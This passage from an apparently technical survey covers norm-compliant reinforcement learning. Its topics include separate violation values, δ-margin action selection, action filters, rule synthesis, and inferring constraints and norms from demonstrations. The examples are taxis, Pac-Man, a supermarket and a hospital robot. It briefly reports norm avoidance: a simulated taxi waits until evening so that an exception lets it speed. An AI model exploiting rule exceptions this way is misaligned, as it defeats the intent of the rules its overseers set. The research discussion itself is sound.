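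Updating Q_R with the next action that the lexicographic rule would choose fixes this, and makes the first corridor worth 6 from the start. Neufeld describes the Q-values as learned individually and does not explicitly specify this update. Without it, a threshold of 0 is not guaranteed to give the most reward possible without violations, even where full compliance is possible.

### What the agents learned

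Neufeld trained agents with both rules for 9,000 games on a 5-by-3 Pac-Man grid with one ghost. The two rules led to the same policy. In 1,000 test games, these agents won 82.0% of the time, against 68.5% for an agent without norms. They ate about a sixth as many ghosts, and their average score was slightly lower, at 434 against 442.

The rules gave different results in a larger maze with two ghosts. A table of Q-values would have been too big for this maze, so the agent estimated each Q-value as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of ghosts within one step. With the weighted sum of Q_R and Q_V, the agent won 91.9% of games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, down from 1.67 without norms. With the threshold of 0, Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he could not violate any norm, and Neufeld left the threshold rule out of the remaining tests in that maze.

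The features also limited which norms the agent could learn. When Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the agent still avoided both, because its features counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. Someone had to notice that the norm depended on colour and change the features, which would be hard to do for many norms. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues observed that most approaches to norm-sensitive agents still suited only modest state spaces.

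### When every action is a violation

A signal that is −1 for every violation does not distinguish a bad action from a worse one, which is why the merchant fought the bandits when it should have unloaded its goods. Neufeld fixed this in 2024 by adding a violation count to the choice of action. The agent first keeps the actions with the highest Q_V, then keeps those that break the fewest norms at the current step, and finally chooses among those by Q_R.

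The order of the first two steps matters. Neufeld tested it on a map with four dangerous areas, where the merchant had to cross the first and could then enter or avoid the second. Avoiding the second would force it to cross the other two. The trained merchant entered the second area, breaking the norm once when it could have complied, to avoid two later violations. An agent that compared only the immediate violation counts would have avoided the second area.

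However, Q_V still depends on how many steps contain a violation, not on how many norms the agent breaks. Suppose one route takes the robot through a single ward cell with its loudspeaker on at night and a bed crossing in front of it, which breaks three norms at once. Another route takes it quietly through two ward cells, breaking one norm in each. Without discounting, the first route has a Q_V of −1 and the second −2, so the robot takes the first. The violation count cannot correct this, because it only breaks ties. If the signal were −3 for a step that breaks three norms, the robot would take the quiet route.

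### A margin for small differences

π-NoCCHIO, the system in which an argumentation judge decides whether a norm applies, uses a signal of this kind. The agent learns Q_V from the sum of the judge's verdicts on all the norms. In tasks that end, Alcaraz recommends not discounting Q_V, so that a distant but inevitable violation keeps its full weight, although his own experiments used a discount factor of 0.99.

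Alcaraz keeps violations out of the reward because a reward with no upper limit can outweigh any penalty. He compares this to Pascal's wager, where the prospect of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation would not help, because an agent about to lose 10 points could escape the loss by breaking a norm, and breaking a second norm would bring no further penalty. The argument against penalties is strongest where the designer cannot tell in advance how much reward is available, since a sufficient penalty always exists in a finite problem with known rewards.

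In his example, an autonomous taxi has to pick up a customer near a parking spot in a city. Stopping on the road has a Q_R of 100 and driving at 70 kph has a Q_R of 80, but each has a Q_V of −1. Driving on to the parking spot has a Q_V of 0, with a Q_R of 60 at 50 kph and 40 at 30 kph. Under the lexicographic rule, the taxi rules out the two violations and drives to the parking spot at 50 kph.

This rule can be too strict when violations are uncertain. Alcaraz gives three actions:

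| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under the strict rule, the agent picks a, although c earns 50% more reward with only a small expected violation. Alcaraz's δ-lexicographic selection keeps every action whose Q_V is within a margin δ of the best one. With δ = 0.3, both a and c remain, and the agent picks c because its reward is higher. For the last objective, the agent takes the best action with no margin. Setting δ = 0 gives the strict rule.

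The margin also protects against learning errors. Two routes may both be fully compliant, but unfinished learning could leave one with a Q_V of −0.001 and the other with −0.002. Under the strict rule, the robot would discard the second route even if it were much shorter. With a small δ, the robot would treat the two as equal and take the shorter one.

A margin is relative to the best action available, whereas a threshold is absolute. If every route has at least three violations, a threshold of −1 has no effect and the agent takes the route with the fewest violations. With a margin of 1, the agent could still accept a fourth violation in return for more reward.

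Alcaraz tested both versions of the rule in a small grid world where a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a building for a reward of 100. Each move carries a penalty of 1, or 0.5 at high speed. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road, with exceptions for the last two. He trained the agents for 2 million steps and watched a run of the final policy.

| Environment | What was different | Result |
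|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | The basic version | No violations, and a reward of 77 out of a possible 79 |
| Taxi-B | Waiting is free until the taxi has a passenger, and collecting one earns a reward | No violations, and the highest possible reward of 140.5 |
| Taxi-C | The speed limit sometimes applies despite the exception | The taxi obeyed the limit when told to |
| Taxi-D | One pavement tile offers a useful shortcut | With δ = 0 the taxi kept to the road; with δ = 1 it took the shortcut |

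The two points are missing in Taxi-A because one of the exceptions depended on the time of day, and the taxi could not tell exactly when morning would end. It therefore moved back one step before collecting its passenger.

In Taxi-B, the taxi waited until evening to pick up passengers, because a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late and was allowed to speed. This is norm avoidance. A separate Q-value does not prevent it, because speeding no longer lowers Q_V once an exception defeats the norm.

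Taxi-C tested a way to control the norms after training. The state includes a switch for each norm, which an operator can set to on, off or "let the judge decide". The agent learns to respond to the switches by training with random settings. The operator cannot add a new norm this way, because the agent has never trained with it.

Taxi-D shows that the margin can change the taxi's behaviour, but the shortcut was a single tile. Alcaraz describes a margin of 1 as tolerating one violation, but with the standard Q-learning update, the taxi would be allowed another violation at every decision. Suppose the hospital ward has a side door at every cell. The Q_V for entering another cell is calculated as if the robot will leave by the next door, so going on always looks just one violation worse than leaving. A margin of 1 allows that each time, so the robot could travel the length of the ward. The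 same happens with a threshold of −1. To allow only one violation per trip, a designer would have to include the number of past violations in the state.

Alcaraz argues against putting a penalty in the agent's reward, but none of the four environments included an agent with such a penalty. The experiments therefore show that the two rules work in a small world, but not whether they work better than a penalty.

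### Filtering the actions

Q_V is an estimate, so the agent can misjudge an action that the theorem prover would immediately identify as a violation. The normative supervisor can therefore also filter a trained agent's actions. In each state it removes the actions that violate a norm, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. If every action violates a norm, the original filter keeps the actions that conflict with the fewest applicable rules.

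Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues wanted a system that could accommodate changing values and justify its judgements without losing the optimal behaviour the agent had already learned. A filter does well on the first two aims because the designer can change a norm without retraining the agent, and the supervisor can record each violation together with the alternatives that were available. An agent that has only its Q-values has no record of which norm made an action unattractive. To recover some of this information, Neufeld suggests restarting the supervisor to write a report whenever the agent commits a violation.

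Optimal behaviour is harder to preserve, because the filter checks only the next action. The delivery robot's first step towards the ward is still in the corridor, so the filter allows it, and the robot takes it because its Q-values are still 16 and 12. At the edge of the ward, the robot's only move is to enter. No compliant action remains, so the filter allows the move. The robot therefore breaks the norm on every trip, as it did without a filter. A Q_V of −2 for the ward route would have accounted for these violations while the robot was still at the dock.

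If the robot could turn back, the filter would return it to the dock. But moving to the ward would still have the highest Q-value there, so the robot would go back and forth between the two. Neufeld gives a similar example of a self-driving car whose planned route leads to a private road. At best, the car has to turn round and find another way. If the street leading there is one-way, it must either trespass or reverse illegally.

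The small Pac-Man game shows how much this can cost:

| Training | Filter during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Task reward and violations | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward and violations | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter stopped the agent without norms from eating ghosts, but it also made that agent play very badly. Agents that had learned about violations in training did better with the filter than without it. Their violations fell from 0.142 ghosts to 0.001, which suggests that nearly all the remaining violations were avoidable when they happened, since the filter can prevent a violation only when a compliant action is available. The agents had misjudged those actions, and the filter corrected their choices.

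In the larger maze, the filter changed the share of games won by less than two percentage points, so the collapse in the small game is not typical of filters in general. Agents in the larger maze ate 0.043 forbidden ghosts per game with the filter alone, 0.034 with training on violations, and 0.021 with both. Neufeld thinks the filtered agent sometimes got trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one, while the other agents learned to avoid some of these traps. The filter did better when the agent was permitted to eat blue ghosts. With the features that ignored colour, the filtered agent ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones, because the filter read the colour from the labels.

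A designer could also apply the filter during training, so that the Q-values adapt to it. This would solve the problem for the robot that can turn back. A visit to the edge of the ward wastes two steps, which lowers the value of that first step to 12 − 2 = 10, so the robot learns to go around. It would not help the robot that can't turn back, because the filter still lets that robot through the ward, the task reward still adds up to 16, and nothing in training marks the trip as a violation. With a penalty or a separate Q_V, the robot would learn to avoid getting into that position.

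Filtering has a different advantage during training. An agent that learns from penalties has to break norms to find out that violations lower its return, while a filtered agent avoids every violation for which there is an alternative and has fewer actions to explore. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little restrict the agent's actions to speed up learning. Their agent infers from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory in certain states, and the system then forces it to take them, which greatly reduces the complexity of the learning problem.

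### Rules drawn from the agent's own Q-values

The second Q-value and the filter both need a designer to write the norms. In *A categorization of runtime norm synthesis in normative multi-agent systems*, Kadir and Selamat (2019) argue that designers should ideally not have to specify each rule, because norms keep changing. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Dynamic Norm Generation*, Hosseini (2010) had already used reinforcement learning to extract norms that agents could reuse in other settings. In *Norm Augmented Reinforcement Learning Agents With Synthesized Normative Rules*, Kadir, Selamat and Krejcar (2024) extract rules from an agent's Q-learning and use them to guide its choices.

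Kadir and colleagues start from a framework called dynamic deontics, which treats prohibition and obligation as the two ends of a scale, so a rule can be more or less binding. The framework turns what an agent has learned into explicit rules, each of which pairs a state with an action and has a weight, or "salience", that places it on the scale. The original framework only extracted rules, so they added a component that prepares the rules for reuse and a model, the Norm Augmented Q-Table, that writes them back as changes to the weights of Q-values. The task reward stays the same, but the agent becomes more likely to choose actions that the rules favour and less likely to choose those they discourage.

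Kadir and colleagues tested rules synthesised while the agent was learning (online) and rules synthesised outside the learning run (offline). The agent's performance improved only with offline rules that had been edited and given absolute salience values. The researchers attribute the method's limits to unstable salience and conclude that both the extraction and the preparation of rules need improvement.

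The delivery robot shows how salience can become unstable. After its first trip through the ward, the first step of that route had a Q-value of −0.5, while the way around, which the robot had not tried, was still at 0. A rule drawn from the Q-values at that point would discourage the ward, but the same procedure would favour it once the robot had learned the true values of 16 for the ward and 12 for the way around. If the system wrote the early rule back into the Q-values, the rule would steer the robot away from the experience it needed to correct them. Rules drawn from a finished table avoid this problem, but they contain no new information for the agent that produced the table, so they are more useful to an agent that has yet to learn the task.

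The need for editing also weakens the case for automatic synthesis, which saves the designer less work if a person has to inspect and correct the rules before they help.

### Whether such rules are norms

A more basic problem is that the finished table would give the robot something like an obligation to go through the ward, because that route earns the most reward. Writing this rule back into the table would raise the ward's Q-value further. The hospital's actual norm forbids that route, but the robot's reward doesn't reflect it.

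Alcaraz raises a related objection to Scheutz and Little's work. Someone who takes an item from a shop is obliged to pay, but someone who takes the lift to the tenth floor instead of the stairs is only doing what is convenient. If convenience were enough to make a norm, every action that earned less than the maximum would be forbidden. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* shows that any agent that maximises value can be described as having an obligation to take the best action in each state, though the description loses information. Being able to write an agent's preferences as obligations is therefore no evidence that a norm exists.

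Kadir and colleagues defend the term "norm synthesis" by defining a norm broadly, as either a rule of expected behaviour in a society or behaviour that is common there. In the second sense, a regular pattern among learning agents can be a norm before anyone has written it down. They describe synthesis as a cycle in which behaviour emerges and a system then detects it and represents it as a rule. The aim is to turn implicit social norms into explicit ones that people can read and other agents can adopt. They count synthesis as a form of norm identification.

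Another, more practical argument is that reinforcement learning could reduce the need for designers to specify conflicts, because an agent discovers from its rewards which situations go badly. IRON, an earlier framework for generating norms automatically, requires the designer to specify which states are conflicts, such as collisions, and then produces rules to avoid them.

This defence works when other agents shape the rewards. Suppose the hospital has many robots and most keep to the right. A robot that keeps to the left will be blocked by oncoming ones and lose a point for every step it waits. Its Q-values will come to favour the right, and a rule extracted from them will match a real convention in the building. But the Q-values will also favour the shortcut through the ward, and they don't show which of the two preferences reflects a convention. An observer could find out by checking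 whether the preference for the right disappears when the other robots are removed, or whether anyone objects when a robot breaks the rule.

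## Extracting norms from demonstrations

A new delivery robot could learn a hospital's norms by watching the robots already working there. If they all go around a ward, there may be a norm against entering it. But if that is also the shortest route, they would go around even without a norm. A demonstration contains only states and actions, so it can look the same in both cases. To tell whether there is a norm, the learner needs more information or has to make an assumption.

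The most useful extra information is how much reward the demonstrators gave up. On the original map, each trip around the ward earns 12 instead of 16, and a norm would explain the loss. If the trip around earned 16 and the alternative earned 12, reward alone would explain the demonstrators' choice.

### Norms inside a learned reward

Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts without knowing the demonstrator's reward and looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, or close to it. Many functions usually qualify, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Even if the learner knows the robot's reward for a delivery and penalty for a step, any penalty above 2 per ward cell would explain the trips around the ward, and so would a bonus of 5 for taking the other route. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and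 colleagues introduced in 2008, narrows the choice by assuming that demonstrators take high-reward trajectories more often than others, but not always.

The norm stays implicit in the reward the method finds. A low reward for the ward could mean that entering is forbidden or that the floor there is slippery.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested inverse reinforcement learning on a norm that depends on the past. A care robot should give care exactly when the patient's latest signal was consent. At each step, the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The state records the current signal, if there is one, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. The researchers ran 500 trials, each with 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. In every trial, the robot that learned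 from the demonstrations erred in 30% to 70% of steps, by giving care without consent or withholding it despite consent.

The specific problem was that the algorithm attached rewards only to states. The robot's action affects the record of care in the next state but never the patient's next signal, so under such a reward the same action is best in every state. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time, which fits the results. Kasenberg and colleagues blame the robot's lack of memory, since the state usually doesn't contain the latest signal. But the state does record the robot's previous action, so the robot could give care after consent, stop after a withdrawal, and otherwise repeat what it did before. A reward for combinations of states and actions could have produced this behaviour.

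Their argument does hold for norms that depend on past events the state doesn't record. If the state records only the robot's position, no reward function over states and actions can express the blood-sample deadline. A designer could add the missing information to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that this requires knowing in advance which parts of the past will matter, which is almost the same as knowing the norm.

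### Inferring constraints from a known reward

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines inverse constrained reinforcement learning as inferring from demonstrations the implicit constraints that experts follow. The learner typically knows the task reward, so it can treat reward that the experts passed up as evidence of a constraint. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the inference for an expert that acts optimally. If an action would have earned more than the expert's choice and the expert never takes it, the action must violate a constraint. If it would have earned no more, its absence is not evidence of a constraint, because the expert had no reason to take it.

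Real demonstrators make mistakes, so Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this logic into a question of probability. They use the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

Here R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible trajectories. A constraint removes trajectories from this sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any trajectory a demonstrator took.

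Suppose the delivery robot has only two routes, one through the ward that earns 16 and one around it that earns 12. Without a constraint, the model gives the route around the ward a probability of e¹² / (e¹⁶ + e¹²), or 1.8%. If the ward is forbidden, the probability is 100%. One trip around the ward is therefore about 56 times as likely with the constraint, and two trips are about 3,100 times as likely. In a building where the rewards are swapped, the route around the ward has a probability of 98.2% even without a constraint. One trip is then only 1.02 times as likely with the constraint, and ten trips are 1.2 times as likely. Avoiding the ward is therefore much stronger evidence of a constraint in the first building than in the second.

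The strength of the evidence also depends on how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. The model represents a more erratic robot by scaling down the rewards. If the rewards are cut to a tenth of their size, one trip on the original map favours the constraint by a factor of only 2.5.

If any set of constraints is allowed, the best explanation always forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature, such as a type of floor. The algorithm picks the candidate that removes the most remaining probability and stops when another constraint would improve the match with the demonstrations by less than a set threshold. Its first two constraints are guaranteed to remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and the guarantee never falls below 63% however many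 constraints it adds.

The researchers first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It correctly found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was on the right, so agents would hardly ever have made that move even without the ban. Similarly, a hospital rule against something that no robot has a reason to do would not change how the robots behave.

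In the second test, 16 volunteers walked past an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had already learned a reward function from people crossing the empty space. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it also marked three clear cells as forbidden. A stricter threshold would have reduced such errors but risked missing more of the real constraints.

The method does not distinguish norms from physical obstacles. Scobee and Sastry count anything "infeasible or prohibited" as a constraint. In their example of a car, a speed limit of 100 km/h and the engine's maximum acceleration of 4 m/s² both appear as behaviour missing from the demonstrations. An agent that learned the speed limit this way would treat it as a physical limit.

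The method also requires demonstrations without violations. If nine robots go around the ward and a tenth goes through it, that one trip rules out the constraint. Bayesian methods can tolerate the violation because they weigh each trip as evidence.

Later work relaxed other assumptions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to worlds where actions have uncertain outcomes, and estimated the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) started from the same maximum-likelihood problem and, according to Yue and colleagues, extended the method to continuous states and actions.

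### When the inferred constraint is too broad

Suppose the delivery robots never enter the linen store, because no parcels go there. A learner that can choose from a flexible enough set of constraints may infer that the store is forbidden as well as the ward. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, address this by combining demonstrations of different tasks that share the same constraints. Laundry robots enter the linen store but still avoid the ward, so adding their recordings lets the learner rule out a ban on the store but not one on the ward.

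Their method is a game between two players. One player chooses policies that earn as much reward as possible within the current constraint. The other looks for a constraint that these policies violate more than the experts do. In the version with several tasks, each task has its own policy, but all the policies must satisfy the same constraint.

Recovering the exact constraint takes a lot of data. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible when there are as many distinct expert policies as state-action pairs, and when the constraint reduces the reward in every task. For a floor plan of 200 cells with four moves in each, that means 800 expert policies. They therefore consider exact recovery the wrong target for realistic problems. Instead, they prove that for a single task their method can produce a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and, after enough iterations, violates the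 true constraint hardly any more than the expert does. This is enough for a robot that only has to do the job safely, but it doesn't identify the norm, because two constraints that differ only in places the experts never visit remain equally plausible.

A constraint can also be too broad because of how the demonstrator moves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, a set that can be larger than the set of failure states. If the demonstrators cannot turn back from the last corridor cell before the ward, they will avoid that cell too, and the learner will mark it as forbidden. This rule is too strict for a newer robot that can turn around.

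Yue and colleagues examined whether learners need an explicit constraint, or whether they can instead add a correction to the known reward that makes the experts' behaviour optimal, which is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In their example, an unsafe path earns 2 and a safe one earns 1, but the expert takes the safe path. A correction of −1.5 lowers the unsafe path to 0.5, which reproduces the expert's choice. In a new environment where the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5, the corrected value of the unsafe path is 1, so the agent takes it. The correction fails for the same reason as a penalty that is too small for a new map, whereas an explicit ban on the unsafe state would still work.

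Yue and colleagues transferred what each method had learned in four small grid worlds to versions with larger rewards and less predictable movement. The corrections led to unsafe policies, while agents with explicit constraints learned to avoid violations. However, the constraints needed more data, and the theoretical bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. Safe transfer is also guaranteed only for hard constraints, which the agent may never violate.

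*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could match or beat constraint inference on benchmarks. The two results are compatible, because a correction can work well in the environment where the agent learned it and fail elsewhere. The tests with transfer are more relevant to norms, since a norm should still hold when the building or the delivery reward changes.

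Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, put the constraint directly into the action values. They train Q-values that combine the known task reward with an assessment, based on the demonstrations, of how safe each state is. They aim to balance caution against high-reward trajectories that may include unsafe steps. These Q-values can guide behaviour, but a low one could mean either that an action is dangerous or that it earns little task reward.

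### Inferring weights and formulas

The constraints discussed so far forbid particular states, actions or features. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz instead express norms as formulas of temporal logic, which can also cover deadlines and sequences.

In one strand of this work, the designer supplies the norms and the learner infers a weight for each one, which represents its importance. When norms conflict, the agent minimises the total weight of those it violates, and suspends as few as possible for as short a time as possible. The learner looks for the weights that best fit the behaviour it has observed. Suppose repairs force the hospital's robots to choose between crossing one ward cell and missing the deadline for a blood sample. The deadline must have a larger weight than one step in the ward if they cross, and a smaller one if they wait at the dock.

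Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, try to infer the formulas themselves. They score each candidate in two ways:

- **Fit.** The violation cost of a trajectory is the smallest number of time steps that one would have to delete to make the formula true, with later steps discounted. A trip through two ward cells has a cost of 2 under "never in the ward", before discounting. A good formula gives the demonstrations a much lower cost than random behaviour.
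- **Complexity.** This is the number of symbols in the formula.

A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates a population of 100 formulas for 50 generations. It keeps the formulas that no other formula beats on both scores, and the designer has to choose among them.

The first test shows why the learner should look at actions as well as outcomes. An agent tries to always be in a good state, but its attempts succeed only 1% of the time. When Kasenberg and Scheutz scored formulas by the states the agent reached, the correct formula appeared in only 2 of 20 runs. In most runs, a formula that is always false scored highest, because the behavior of an agent that almost always fails fits that formula about as well as it fits the correct one. When they scored formulas by the actions the agent chose, the correct formula appeared in all 20 runs.

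In the second test, a robot was supposed to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, and had to recharge its battery as needed. The algorithm never returned the formula for this rule. In every run it found "the room is always clean" and "the room will always be clean at some later point". Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the first describes the robot's behaviour better than the original formula, because it is simpler and leads to the same trajectories. But the two formulas can lead to different behaviour in other settings. A robot that has to keep the room clean could shut the door to keep dirt out instead of vacuuming. Each run took about nine hours when the algorithm scored actions, although the world had only 77 states.

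A clean room could also be the robot's goal rather than a norm it follows. The method compares demonstrations with random behaviour, and a robot that efficiently pursues a reward is just as far from random as one that follows a norm. Kasenberg and colleagues tested this in 2018 by giving every cell of a 4-by-4 grid a random reward, recording agents that maximised it, and running norm inference on the recordings. These demonstrators had no norms, but in many of the 50 trials, an agent that followed the inferred "norms" earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

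The researchers present this as an advantage, because the formulas can predict behaviour even when no norm produced it. They compare it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For norm identification, however, such a formula is a false positive. A new robot would learn a rule about the ward from colleagues who were only taking the shortest route.

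### Treating what nobody did as forbidden

Scheutz and Little wanted something simpler and faster than a search through formulas. Their algorithm keeps separate records for each task and goes through the demonstrations one step at a time:

1. The first action it sees in a state becomes obligatory there.
2. If demonstrators repeat that action, nothing changes.
3. If a demonstrator takes a different action in the same state, both become permitted, and the obligation ends.
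4. Every action that no demonstrator has taken in a state is forbidden there.

The agent then learns its task with ordinary Q-learning, except that it has to take the obligatory action where there is one and choose among the permitted actions elsewhere. Because it can combine parts of different demonstrations, it may find a better route than any demonstrator took. If one shopper takes the quickest path to the baskets and another takes the quickest path to the checkout, the agent can learn to do both.

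More demonstrations can turn an obligation into a permission, but never the reverse. If one robot cuts through the ward, the shortcut therefore becomes permanently permitted. If that robot was an exception because it was carrying emergency drugs, but the state doesn't record what robots carry, the shortcut still becomes permitted for every robot.

Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one, and a "forbidden" action just a poor one. The table shows what can be concluded with each of four methods if every recorded robot goes around the ward.

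| Method | Way around is longer than the ward route | Way around is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Many rewards fit, and only some penalise the ward | Many rewards fit, and only some penalise the ward |
| Constraint inference with a known reward | The ward is probably forbidden | Hardly any evidence about the ward |
| Temporal-logic inference | "Never in the ward" fits well | "Never in the ward" fits well |
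| Scheutz and Little's algorithm | Going around is obligatory | Going around is obligatory |

### The supermarket test

Scheutz and Little tested their algorithm in Proper Shopper, a simulated supermarket with twelve norms, including bans on shoplifting, colliding with other shoppers and leaving a cart unattended. In the first task, the agent had to reach the shopping baskets from anywhere in the store. Of the store's 437 cells, 88 are inaccessible or already at the goal. From 1,000 demonstrations, the algorithm found an obligatory action in 278 of the remaining 349 cells, so the agent had nothing to learn in about 80% of them.

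The constrained agent completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an unconstrained Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. The constrained agent also committed no violations. On the full shopping task, an ordinary Q-learning agent could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

All the demonstrations came from one trained agent, which would normally take the same action each time it reached the same cell. The algorithm found an obligation almost wherever the agent was consistent, and would have done so even in a store without norms, so the figure of 278 is not a count of norms.

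The demonstrator had also learned the norms from hand-written code. Monitors in the simulation detected each violation and subtracted 50 from its reward, so someone had already specified every norm the second agent had to learn. This is a reasonable way to produce compliant demonstrations for a test, but it affects the comparison of speed. The constrained agent's results leave out the demonstrator's 2,500 training episodes, during which it could break norms. The constrained agent does save training time if demonstrations already exist, for example from human shoppers.

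Scheutz and Little also ran maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the basket task. After about 50 hours, it recovered a reward of 1,000 for reaching the baskets and −1 for each step. This is close to the demonstrator's task reward, but nothing in it corresponds to a norm.

A second algorithm looks for more general obligations. It finds locations that all the demonstrations pass through and checks which facts have changed between one location and the next. From two shopping trips with different lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay, and be at the exit. These rules no longer depend on particular cells, so they could apply in another store. But only paying is clearly a norm. Picking up food is the purpose of the trip, and most people would consider a basket a convenience. The algorithm can't distinguish these because every successful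 shopper does all of them.

### Unseen states and mixed histories

The researchers argue that no action the algorithm permits can violate a norm, as long as actions always have their intended effect. This is true if the current state determines whether an action is a violation, but some of the supermarket's norms depend on time, such as one that forbids standing near the exit for too long. If one demonstrator pauses there for a single step and another walks on, the algorithm permits both actions. Since the state in the basket task contains only the agent's position, the agent could then pause repeatedly until it broke the norm. Actions taken from compliant demonstrations can therefore combine into a violation, although this did not happen in the experiment.

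An agent can also end up by chance in a state that no demonstrator visited, where every action counts as forbidden. This would happen if a porter pushed the delivery robot into the ward. Scheutz and Little suggest that the agent could try actions until it reaches a familiar state, follow its more general obligations, or consult a language model or a database of common-sense knowledge, but they have not tested these ideas.

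A classifier that generalises from demonstrations can wrongly permit behaviour it has never seen, whereas forbidding everything unseen is at least cautious. In a traffic experiment, *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) used recordings of drivers who entered a crosswalk only when the light was green, no pedestrian was within three metres and no emergency vehicle was present. The recordings never showed a car entering on green with a pedestrian on the crosswalk. A classifier trained on them relied on the green light, so it never flagged that violation. About 81 situations were missing from the demonstrations, and the paper added a written rule to cover them. Demonstrations of good behaviour are least informative about the situations careful drivers avoid, which may be where a norm matters most.

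### Learning rules and penalties together

Inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that infers logical rules from examples, can extend a norm beyond the cells where the evidence came from. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, combine it with deep Q-learning. Their system starts with a task reward and a set of expert trajectories, and repeats four steps:

1. The deep Q-learner trains on the reward and any penalties found so far.
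2. The system looks for a "seed constraint", an action that the learner considers best in some state but that no expert took there.
3. A rule-learning program called ACUITY generalises the seed constraints into a logical rule.
4. Every action that the rule covers incurs a penalty in the next round of training, and newer rules bring larger penalties.

The second step uses the same evidence as constraint inference. If the robot's Q-values favour going through the ward but the experts go around it, entering the ward becomes a seed constraint. If going around is already the best route, a well-trained learner will choose it too, so entering the ward does not become a seed constraint. Seed constraints found early in training are less reliable, for the same reason as rules drawn from Q-values that are still being learned.

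In a traffic simulation, the system learned that a move is invalid if it takes the car off the road or into a junction when the light is red. A person can read and correct these rules, and the rules also apply to roads that the experts never used. However, the designer still has to provide the predicates, such as "on the road". Without a predicate for "in the ward", the delivery robot could at best learn a list of cells or some other property those cells share.

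Deane and Ray then enlarged the map and put a pothole in the road. In the new expert trajectories, the car left the road to get around it. An agent that treated "stay on the road" as a hard constraint could not get past. Symplex learned an additional rule against driving into the pothole, without restarting its learning, and gave it a larger penalty than the rule against leaving the road. The car therefore left the road and continued to its goal.

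The researchers describe this as learning an exception, but the rule about staying on the road has not changed. Leaving the road is still invalid, and the car does it because the alternative is worse. To get an actual exception, a user could reject the original rule and direct ACUITY towards a version that mentions potholes.

Making newer penalties larger doesn't guarantee the right choice. Suppose the detour requires two moves off the road, each with a penalty of 5, and adds two steps that each lose 1. The detour then loses 12 in total, so the car would still drive into the pothole if its penalty were 8, even though 8 is larger than 5.

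The order of the demonstrations also matters. If the system had learned about potholes first and the edge of the road second, the newer rule against leaving the road would have the larger penalty, and the car might drive through the pothole. A newer rule can be an exception to an older one, but it can also be a minor rule that happened to come up late.

Deane and Ray illustrate their system with a few learned rules and a diagram of the pothole. Their three-page paper gives no violation counts, training times or penalty sizes, and does not compare the system with another method. They say that help from a user speeds up learning, but report no measurements of this. The example shows that the loop can produce readable rules and override one of them, but not how often it finds the right rule or how many demonstrations it needs.

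## Learning norms from sanctions and group behaviour

Robots may avoid the ward because of a norm or for some other reason. If a nurse scolds a robot for coming out of the ward, a norm becomes more likely, because people rarely scold a robot for its route unless there is a rule about it. Sanctions can therefore help a newcomer identify norms. They can also give it a reason to comply, and researchers have built agents that use sanctions for one or both purposes.

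### Working back from a sanction

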